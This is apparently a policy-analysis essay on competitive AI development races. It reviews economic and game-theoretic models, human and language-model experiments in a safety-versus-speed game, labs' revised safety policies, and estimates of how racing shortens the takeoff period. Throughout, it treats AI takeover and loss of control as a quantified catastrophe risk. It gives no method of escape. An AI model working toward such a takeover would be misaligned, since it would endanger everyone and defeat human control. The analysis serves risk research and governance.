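Rivals can't realistically choose to be ignorant of their own abilities, but they can choose whether to see each other's progress, which the table's last two columns compare. In these examples, openness makes no difference to the risk at an enmity of 1 and lowers it at 0.5. Secrecy can be safer when capability matters more than it does in the table.

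*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states to develop a dangerous military technology. In the model, a small lead makes a state more likely to win but does not guarantee it. If states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. The first effect usually outweighs the second, so openness usually lowers the risk, but not when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

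Armstrong and colleagues assume such a contest, since the highest score always wins in their model. The two models therefore differ mainly in how much a little extra speed helps. Among today's labs, a little extra speed seldom gives a lasting lead. In late 2025, for example, four companies overtook each other within 25 days. This favors openness, at least until a lab believes it is close to an intelligence explosion that would make its lead permanent. Openness may also help rivals who compete repeatedly to hold back together, an effect that a model of a single race leaves out.

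False beliefs about a rival can also be dangerous. *Information Hazards in AI Races* points out that a developer may raise the risk by investing too much in capability if it overestimates its rival. American scientists made this mistake when they raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which had largely given up on building one.

States that are behind in a race sometimes wait to deploy a technology until they know how to make it safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when they would deploy it sooner. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up with the leader. The danger comes from a capable laggard that strongly fears losing. China is certainly capable, since it is a few months behind and has many skilled researchers. It is less clear how much its government fears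 losing, because its published plans hardly mention AGI.

### Cheaper and more expensive compute

Governments can change the price of compute more easily than they can change how much rivals dislike each other. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) ask whether changing that price would make developers safer. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance grows with compute raised to the power β, and safety with compute raised to the power α. A third number, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

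If a developer multiplies all its compute by *k* and divides it in the same proportions as before, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of *k*^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 9 to 1, a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If θ is 2, doubling the compute lowers the odds to 6.4 to 1, or 86 percent. If θ is 0.5, it raises them to 10.7 to 1, or 91 percent. With identical developers, more expensive compute therefore makes AI safer only when θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers know far less about how safety improves with compute than about how performance does, so nobody can say with confidence which case applies to advanced AI.

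Export controls raise the price for one side only. In the model, a developer with a large enough price advantage can win easily and still spend heavily on safety, so the risk of disaster falls close to zero. A smaller advantage can increase the risk. Jensen and colleagues think it likely that safety gets much harder as performance rises. If so, helping a developer that is behind catch up is dangerous because it makes the race closer.

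The chip controls can be defended on safety as well as military grounds, because a longer American lead would leave more room for caution. But American developers also compete with each other, so OpenAI gains no room for caution from being nine months ahead of DeepSeek if it is only weeks ahead of Anthropic.

The model also bears on Anthropic's long-standing claim that careful companies should be at the frontier so that less careful ones are not alone there. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes safety is expensive to achieve. Subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors usually makes the outcome safer. If the developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious, the subsidy often makes the outcome less safe, because the harm from added competition outweighs the benefit of added care. Whether Anthropic's strategy helps would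 then depend on how much more careful it is than OpenAI or Google, which outsiders cannot easily measure. The model assumes that no developer can leave the race, so it cannot be used to predict whether a large subsidy to one would lead the others to quit.

### When rules help and when they hurt

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates developers who copy others that earn more, rather than calculating their best strategy. A safe developer moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one moves at a higher speed *v* but has a probability *p* of losing everything it has gained.

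Consider a short race in which the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. Two unsafe developers finish *v* times as fast as two safe ones and keep their gains with probability 1 − *p*. The safe pair therefore earns more per unit of time if *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

For safe behavior to spread by imitation, it must pass a harder test. Suppose half of a developer's rivals are safe and half are unsafe. A safe developer shares the prize with a safe rival and gets nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and shares it with an unsafe one, each time *v* times as fast. Safe behavior earns more only if 3*v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

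*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When the risk is above 78 percent, developers choose safety without regulation. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would all be better off developing safely, but each develops unsafely, so regulation helps. Below 33 percent, Han and colleagues conclude that regulation does harm, because unsafe development earns more even after accounting for its failures.

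That last conclusion depends on whose losses are counted. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, by which a 30 percent chance of disaster is acceptable if development is 50 percent faster. They found that the result holds when a setback also hurts other developers in the race, but the calculation still leaves out everyone else. If a failed AI could kill people who had no share in the profits, a regulator would have to intervene at a much lower risk of disaster.

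In a long race, regular income matters more than the distant prize, and safe developers do better. Han and colleagues find that developers in such a race can be too cautious about small risks, and that a government should then encourage them to take more. Prasad and Welch's view of AI as a race without a finish line would fit this case. Labs that expect to automate their own research within two years, however, are more likely to behave as if the race were short.

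The simulations also assume that every developer competes with every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead placed developers on networks, where each competes only with those it is connected to. When a few developers had many competitors and most had few, unsafe behavior became much less common and there was less need for regulation. Giving every developer the same small number of competitors made almost no difference. In an unequal network, a regulator could concentrate on the few developers with the most competitors. The result may not apply to the frontier, where a handful of labs all compete with each other.

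### People and language models in the same game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of this race on people. They recruited volunteers online, paired them as rival companies, and analyzed 338 players in 172 pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved the company one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

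Only winners could suffer a setback, and those who did lost everything they had earned in the race. For a winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner who had done so in half the rounds faced half that chance.

Players chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. The results did not support two predictions the researchers had made before collecting the data: that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that a player's general taste for gambling would affect their choices.

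The payoffs help explain why the higher risk made so little difference. The rules imply an average race of nine rounds. In a race of that length, two players in the 90 percent group who always chose unsafe development would expect about 7 points each, while two who always chose safe development would get 59 each. But a player who chose unsafe development once against an always-safe rival would win outright, with a 10 percent chance of a setback, and could expect about 99 points. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a player gains by being slightly less safe than the other side.

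A rival's last choice predicted a player's next choice better than the level of risk did. Among players who had just chosen safe development, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last choice was unsafe. Being behind had a less consistent effect. When both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need testing on new data.

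The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people act less safely, because every player had a rival and there was no group playing alone for comparison. And a reckless player risked only their own winnings, whereas a reckless lab could endanger everyone.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 420 runs of the game by seven language models with 340 runs by humans. In the first five rounds, humans chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent, and Google's three Gemini models between 73 and 83 percent. Most models used a narrow range of strategies, while people used many.

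Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models chose unsafe development. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose it in 20 percent of its decisions when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, GPT-5-nano instead chose it more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent).

A further test raises doubts about whether such models understand the game. When Pham and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, about the race, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the expected payoff correctly only 17 percent of the time. The larger models may well do better, but their choices are still weak evidence about how the companies that built them would behave.

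### What the labs have changed

Labs' own decisions are more direct evidence, though the motives behind them are hard to establish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous abilities. Testers had previously had several months, and GPT-4 was tested for about six months before its 2023 release. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts could be true. Automated tests are quick, but they detect only the problems that someone thought to test for.

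The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although the company promised to announce any such change. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that whether it adopted certain protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

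Anthropic made the largest change. In 2023 it promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 it rewrote this policy and dropped the promise. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It also gave reasons that had little to do with rivals, including how hard it is to tell from tests whether a model has become dangerous.

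These policies closely resemble the behavior that Armstrong and colleagues predicted. In their model, the leader's safety rises with its lead, and Anthropic's willingness to pause now depends on how far ahead it is. OpenAI's clause depends on the rival's safety instead of the size of the lead, but it also lets one developer become less careful because another has been reckless.

The resemblance is not conclusive. A company may blame competitors for a decision it wanted to make anyway, since that sounds better than admitting that safety was expensive. A weaker written promise also does not prove that safety work has fallen. Anthropic might have abandoned its old promise as soon as it became difficult to keep, in which case the new policy only describes more accurately what the company would have done. Measuring the effect of competition would require knowing how much compute and staff time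 each lab spends on safety, and labs do not publish this in a comparable form. The policy changes do show that three of the leading labs treat their rivals' conduct as a reason to do less, and are willing to say so in writing.

### When safety helps a company compete

Safety sometimes speeds a developer up, although the discussion so far assumes that it slows developers down. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, θ can be zero or even negative if only safe systems perform well in the market. Their example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy if it were fast but often crashed.

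Safety research has also made language models more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a method for making models do what people intend. Human judges preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The method grew partly out of research on alignment, and it later helped make ChatGPT a success, so a lab that had skipped this work to save time would have fallen behind.

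Safety measures that slowed teams down less would reduce the risk, even if they still slowed them somewhat. Suppose that in the two-team race full safety slowed a team down only half as much. At an enmity of 1, the average risk would fall from 2/3 to 5/12, the same improvement as from halving the enmity. The leader would give up as much speed as before but get twice the safety, until it was completely safe. Research that makes safety measures slow teams down less therefore reduces the danger without requiring anyone to slow down, so a government worried about China may find it easier to accept.

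However, the market rewards only some kinds of safety. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its customers' data, because a leak would hurt the bank. It has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to cause a global catastrophe, since it would share that danger whichever model it bought.

Customers also have to be able to tell which models are safe. Han and colleagues account for this by assuming that an unsafe developer earns nothing in any round in which others discover that it is unsafe. The more often this happens, the less an unsafe developer earns. Discovery depends on testers, who will catch unsafe developers less often if they get a few days with each model rather than months.

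## How much competition shortens the takeoff period

Theorists broadly agree that rivals develop AI faster than a single developer would, but few estimate how much faster. Gan does so with a model in which the takeoff period lasts 18 months if three labs race and 69 months if a speed limit binds all three at once. The limit also lowers the probability of a catastrophe during the takeoff period from 75 percent to 6 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and they are mainly useful for showing which assumptions lead to the conclusion that competition shortens the takeoff period by four years.

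### The parts of the model

Each lab's compute doubles every six months. A lab at full speed spends half of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on serving customers. Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and it rises at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

Here *K* is the lab's compute and *x* is the share it spends on capability research. Because of the square root, a lab needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. φ measures how productive research is when the lab's own AI helps with it. It rises tenfold over the takeoff period, so half of the climb comes in roughly the last three months.

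Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which grows by 0.086 a month. The hazard at any moment is

λ = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−*S*)

State hazard comes from using the models a lab already has, and it accumulates with each month of use. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model, which may behave in unforeseen ways, and it accumulates with each gain in capability. A year of safety research cuts both by about 64% at every later stage. A lab that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the state hazard at that level.

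The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the total hazard over the whole takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed, *H* is 1.39, so the probability is 75 percent. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months.

A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business worth *B* and one lab also wins a prize, Π, which Gan sets at 3*B*. Finishing early helps a lab win but does not guarantee it, since customers can switch to a later model. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish at the same time would have a 55 percent chance of winning.

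### When a lab accepts a month's delay

Let *V* be the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if every lab takes one month longer. Under a common rule, this delay doesn't change any lab's chance of winning. The only drawback for the labs is that they wait longer for their money, which Gan discounts at a rate, *r*, of 0.25 percent a month. The labs would therefore agree to another month as long as *V* is at least 0.25 percent.

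A lab that delays alone faces a much higher cost. Its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. With a prize of 3*B*, that loses it 0.05*B*, or 2.5 percent of the 2*B* it expected to have. Discounting brings the cost of the month to 2.75 percent. The benefit is also smaller, because only one of the three labs has slowed down and the total hazard falls by only *V*/3. The lab accepts the delay only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75 percent, so *V* must be at least 8.25 percent. With *N* labs, the condition is

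*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where π is the prize as a share of everything the labs could win, Π/(Π + *NB*), which is one half here.

The racing lab's hurdle is 33 times as high as the common rule's, and it has three parts. Discounting contributes 0.25 points. The hazard externality contributes 0.5 points, because a lab deciding whether to slow down ignores the safety gain of *V*/3 to each of the other two labs. The contest for the prize contributes the remaining 7.5 points.

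In the main scenario, *V* is larger when labs spend more on capability research. Labs facing a low hurdle therefore cut research much further than racing labs do. Racing labs settle at spending 50 percent of their compute on research, while labs under the common rule go down to 0.06 percent.

### From compute to months

The equation for capability also determines how long the takeoff period lasts at any research share. If *T* is its length in months,

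2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50%/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At *x* = 50 percent, this gives 18 months. Halving the research share to 25 percent gives 22.1 months, and quartering it to 12.5 percent gives about 26.6 months. The delays are short because compute keeps growing, so a slower lab does the later stages of its research with more chips. Only the product of compute and research share matters, so a developer that loses half its compute and keeps its share at 50 percent would also take 22.1 months.

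The formula can be used to roughly check estimates of the gap between the United States and China. A developer with a sixteenth of the compute, which is about China's position according to 80,000 Hours, would take 37 months. If it learned nothing from a rival that started at the same time, it would finish 19 months after that rival. The Institute for Progress estimated that a similar advantage would give a lead of 13 months. The two estimates are of the same order of magnitude, though the formula describes single labs rather than countries.

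Lengthening the takeoff period to 69 months takes a far deeper cut, to about one eight-hundredth of the racing labs' research share. A shared rule this strict would nearly ban capability research. The result also depends on compute doubling every six months, or growing about 2,900-fold in almost six years. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI finds for recent chip sales, it would grow only about 190-fold in that time.

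When Gan allows the rule to delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 percent. The takeoff period then lasts 30 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent.

### The contest and the hazard externality

Gan removes each force in turn to see how much it matters. Without the contest, the prize goes to a random lab regardless of who finishes first. Without the hazard externality, each lab takes into account all the danger its own research creates.

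| Three labs | Hurdle, per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only, no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only, no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months comes from applying the arrival formula to the 3.1 percent share.

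Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the original gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39 percent if the hazard externality has already been removed. The average is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces strengthen each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including its better odds of winning the prize.

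The split looks similar in months. Removing the contest adds 37 months if it is removed before the hazard externality and 32 if it is removed after, out of a total difference of 51. In this scenario, the contest accounts for about two thirds of the time lost to racing, and the hazard externality accounts for the rest.

### More labs, or labs that share everything

A single lab has nobody to race and bears all the commercial losses from a catastrophe, so its hurdle is the same as the common rule's. Each additional lab raises the hurdle, and the second raises it by far the most.

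| Number of labs | Hurdle, per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The takeoff period is the same length with five labs as with four, because safety research uses only the remaining 5 percent of compute and the labs cannot move any more of it into capability research.

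The table assumes that labs split a fixed amount of danger, however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, labs may slow down a little once there are more than three, though total risk still rises with every lab up to five. The table also assumes that each new lab has its own chips, but a new American lab would have to bid against existing labs for them.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that more firms make development faster and riskier, even when they share a fixed pool of resources. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off as a result. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that they do this because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Below that number, giving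 each firm more resources can make development both faster and safer, because the firm can put more into both.

Openness has the opposite effect to adding labs. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so both the contest and the hazard externality would disappear. A lab that speeds up its own private research gets the full benefit of the time it saves but counts only a third of the danger it adds. When research is shared, each lab's work brings the common finishing date forward by only a third as much, so its benefit shrinks to match the share of the danger it counts. In the model, the labs then voluntarily slow to the common rule's pace.

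Partial openness would have a smaller effect. A lab that publishes after six months keeps a six-month head start, and a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to rush that research. The model also leaves out that foreign rivals can read whatever American labs publish. Releasing a finished AI model, as Chinese labs often do, is different from sharing every finding as it happens.

### How far to trust the numbers

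Several of the model's inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It describes three companies, a full-speed takeoff lasting a year and a half, and a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The forecasters wrote that they were "highly uncertain" about these matters and gave the numbers "for the sake of example", so the model's results, though precise, are no more reliable than those numbers.

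They also guessed that the risk would fall to about 40 percent if independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan instead treats 40 percent as the risk that would remain after a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. This assumption determines how much safety labs gain from extra time, and the estimated effect of competition is sensitive to it. If safety research were twice as productive, racing labs would take 14.6 months and labs under a common rule would take about 40 by the arrival formula, so the difference would shrink from 51 months to 26. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even labs under a common rule would go as fast as they could.

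Racing labs also have an incentive to speed up when safety research becomes more productive. A 25 percent increase in its productivity would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their original speed. But they raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent.

Gan imposes the 50 percent research share and chooses κ to match it, so he attributes to the contest whatever discounting and the hazard externality cannot explain. This is why the contest's part of the hurdle is so large. The 50 percent may also be too low. In his companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan reports that one frontier lab's accounts show at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The equivalent share in his scenario is 55 percent, including safety research. If labs spent 75 percent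 on capability research, the takeoff period would last about 16 months, with a 79 percent probability of catastrophe.

The assumed risk of a full-speed takeoff matters more. Ryan Greenblatt also estimates a 75 percent risk for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, but the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent. When Gan refits the model to a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the racing labs' hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the common rule's. The common rule then allows 0.72 percent of compute for research, and the arrival formula gives a takeoff period of 48 months. Racing would shorten it by 30 months instead of 51. The contest also explains less of the gap in risk, at 69 percent if its effect is counted first, 20 percent if it is counted second, and 44 percent on average.

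The calibration fails if the risk from a full-speed takeoff is below about 12 percent. Delay would then reduce the risk so little that labs would spend more than half their compute on capability research even without competition, so no positive value of κ produces the assumed 50 percent. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, below that limit. Gan replies that the model needs the risk from a full-speed takeoff, which should be higher than the overall risk. That is reasonable, but anyone who thinks even a full-speed takeoff is fairly safe cannot use the model to attribute its speed to competition.

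The calibration also fails if the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, and some published median forecasts are as short as nine. Keeping κ at 0.075 avoids this problem. For full-speed takeoff periods of 9 to 36 months, racing labs then finish 45 to 56 months earlier than labs under a common rule. The four-year difference therefore depends much less on the length of the full-speed takeoff period than on how dangerous AI is and how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

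Finally, each lab in the model picks one research share and keeps it throughout, which makes slowing down inefficient. Under the common rule, the labs would take about 64 months to get halfway and only five more to finish, so almost all of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project criticizes fixed shares because extra time is more useful later, when smarter AI can help with safety research. A rule that slowed labs mainly near the end might achieve the same safety in much less than 69 months.

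### Other ways to measure the effect

Competition might also affect how far AI development goes. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that always advance at the same speed and choose only when to stop for good. A monopolist stops when the danger of continuing outweighs the growth in its profits. Two rivals that can see each other perfectly go at least as far as the monopolist, and at most as far as a firm that keeps wrongly expecting its rival to stop. In this model, rivalry cannot make a given level of AI arrive sooner, but it can lead firms to build AI that a monopolist would never build.

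A model of the takeoff period also doesn't explain when the takeoff begins. Before then, competition may matter mainly because it makes companies buy more chips, but Gan takes the growth of compute as given. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. They estimate that if OpenAI's spending slowed as the company had projected, AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

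Slower growth in compute thus delays progress by years, while a one-time halving of compute during the takeoff period delays it by about four months. Slower growth causes the longer delay because it leaves a lab further behind every year, whereas a one-time cut sets the lab back by a fixed amount. If rivalry accounts for much of the growth in spending on chips, it may therefore bring the start of the takeoff forward by years.

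Whitfill and colleagues' theory warrants caution because they tested it on only two families of models and assume that a shortage of compute, rather than of researchers, limits progress. That assumption rules out a takeoff in which AI researchers speed up progress without more chips. METR found that AI's help with research explains most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which suggests that the assumption may already be failing.

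### Adding a foreign rival

The 69-month figure applies only if no foreign lab overtakes the three in the model. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan adds a foreign follower that starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower loses that source of progress and needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The AI Futures Project also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and concludes that American rules alone could gain "at most a year or so". An international agreement might gain years or even decades.

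A rough calculation combines these estimates with the results for three labs. Racing shortens the takeoff period by 51 months. A rule that bound only American labs could recover about 12 of those months before China caught up, giving the 30-month takeoff period with a 47 percent risk. Recovering the other 39 months would require China to slow down too.

If China dropped out and the United States imposed no rule, the takeoff period in the model would still last 18 months, because the three American labs would keep racing each other. China's absence would matter only by making Congress more willing to slow the labs down. We therefore can't conclude that rivalry between states causes three quarters of the speed-up.

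## When rivals hold back without being forced to

In Gan's model, each lab chooses its research share once, so no lab can respond when another slows down. Real rivals watch each other and can change speed at any time. If a disaster would harm all of them, each may be willing to hold back as long as the others do, even without a law or a treaty.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh model this possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the highest level of AI capability that alignment research and institutions can keep safe, rises at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen at any moment while the leading firm is above the threshold, and the risk depends on how far above it the leader is. If the firms pause, the danger lasts until the threshold catches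 up with the leader. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of α a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow at α − β if both race. If both pace, advancing only as fast as the safety threshold, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) and they face no danger. Pacing is at least as good for both if the hazard of racing, λ, is no smaller than the growth they give up:

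λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

If racing firms' profits would grow by 20 percent a year and *g* is 0.5, pacing lowers that growth by 10 percentage points, so both firms gain from pacing if racing carries a hazard of more than 10 percent a year. This example assumes the hazard is constant above the threshold. If it rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

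Above 10 percent, pacing is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by changing its behavior alone. Each firm paces because it expects its rival to pace too, and to respond to racing by racing. But racing is also an equilibrium, so the firms can get stuck in a race that both would prefer to end.

Suppose α is 30 percent, β is 10 percent and the hazard is 12 percent. A firm with a small lead faces a rival that will race whatever the leader does. If the leader paces at the safety threshold, it avoids danger until the rival overtakes it, but its profits grow by only 5 percent a year (half of 30, minus 10). Racing gives it 20 percent growth minus a 12 percent hazard, or 8 percent, so it races. A firm without a lead has even less reason to slow down, because its rival would create the same danger anyway. Slowing down alone is better for the leader only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, which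 is 15 percent here. Racing is no longer an equilibrium when the hazard is above that level.

The table shows what each outcome is worth, in years of current profit, to a firm that discounts future profits at 25 percent a year.

| Hazard of racing, per year | Both race | Both pace | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 12% | 5.9 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
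| 20% | 4.0 | 6.7 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 5 percent a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is 39 percent, but the firms still race, counting only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### What makes pacing easier or harder

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. If safety isn't lagging too far, the leader waits, giving up its lead so that its rival will then hold back too.

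Restraint gets harder the longer the firms put it off. If both are already well above the safety threshold, they must stop completely and remain in danger while safety catches up. With the numbers above and a hazard of 12 percent, two evenly matched firms would wait only if that took no more than about seven months. Otherwise, both would do better to keep racing. At a hazard of 20 percent, they would wait for up to two years.

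Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 4 percent instead of 10, and racing stops being an equilibrium above 6 percent instead of 15. In Gan's model, by contrast, racing labs sped up when safety research became more productive. Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous in Fudenberg and Koh's model too, but the smaller loss of growth from pacing matters more. Still, if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost at full speed, because racing firms are then never far above the threshold.

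Hidden models make cheating easier, because a firm can race in secret until it deploys a model and then keep its lead. With α at 30 percent, β at 10 percent and a hazard of 12 percent, firms can sustain pacing if the delay before deployment is shorter than about 3.2 years, far longer than labs keep their models hidden. If α is instead 60 percent and β is 40 percent, joint growth is the same but a rival's progress hurts much more, and the longest tolerable delay falls to about eight months. Secrecy is therefore most harmful where customers quickly abandon the second-best product. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

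The model has only two firms, and they agree on how large the hazard is. Real labs disagree, and a lab that believes the hazard is 5 percent will race even if its rivals believe it is 20 percent.

### Two governments and a moratorium

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models that competition directly. Two countries each choose whether to adopt a moratorium or race toward superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. In the formulas, a moratorium makes a country safer and slower, but that country can still win. If both countries adopt one, one of them still wins eventually, so the policy is closer to a slowdown than to a ban.

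A country that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* is 1. If the winner raced, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, in which case both countries get −*C*. *C* can be larger than 1, since human extinction could be much worse than losing a contest for power. The gap in capability and σ, a measure of uncertainty, together determine each country's chance of winning.

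If two equally capable countries both pause, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A country that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82 percent but creates a 12 percent risk of catastrophe (15 percent of 82). Racing is then worse than pausing if *C* is above 1.6. If the other country is already racing, however, pausing cuts a country's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent and lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 percent, so pausing alone makes sense only if *C* is above 8.9.

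These thresholds and the corresponding ones for unequal countries produce four cases. In the last column of the table, the leader has a large enough advantage to win 88 percent of the time when both countries choose the same policy.

| Case | Stable outcome | *C* with equal countries | *C* with a clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
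| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Subversion occurs because a leader that pauses gives its rival an opening. In the example, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing. The leader pauses anyway, because it is still likely to win and would lose more from a catastrophe than from a somewhat lower chance of victory. If *C* is above 3.6, the laggard also prefers to pause. A clear lead can make a joint pause more stable, much as a larger lead made the leader safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

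A smaller prize also helps. If *W* falls to 0.7, the thresholds for equal countries fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2. In practice, σ measures how much luck decides the winner, and a country has less reason to cut corners if extra speed often fails to bring victory. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ partly as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas someone always does.

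Whether rivals hold back then depends on how bad governments believe a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm is growing. They cite warnings from leading researchers in 2023, polls showing that most Americans see AI as a threat to humanity, and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. They accept that the prospects for a moratorium still appear limited. Their evidence about governments also predates the Trump administration's official aim of winning the race. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

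### Racing as a problem of trust

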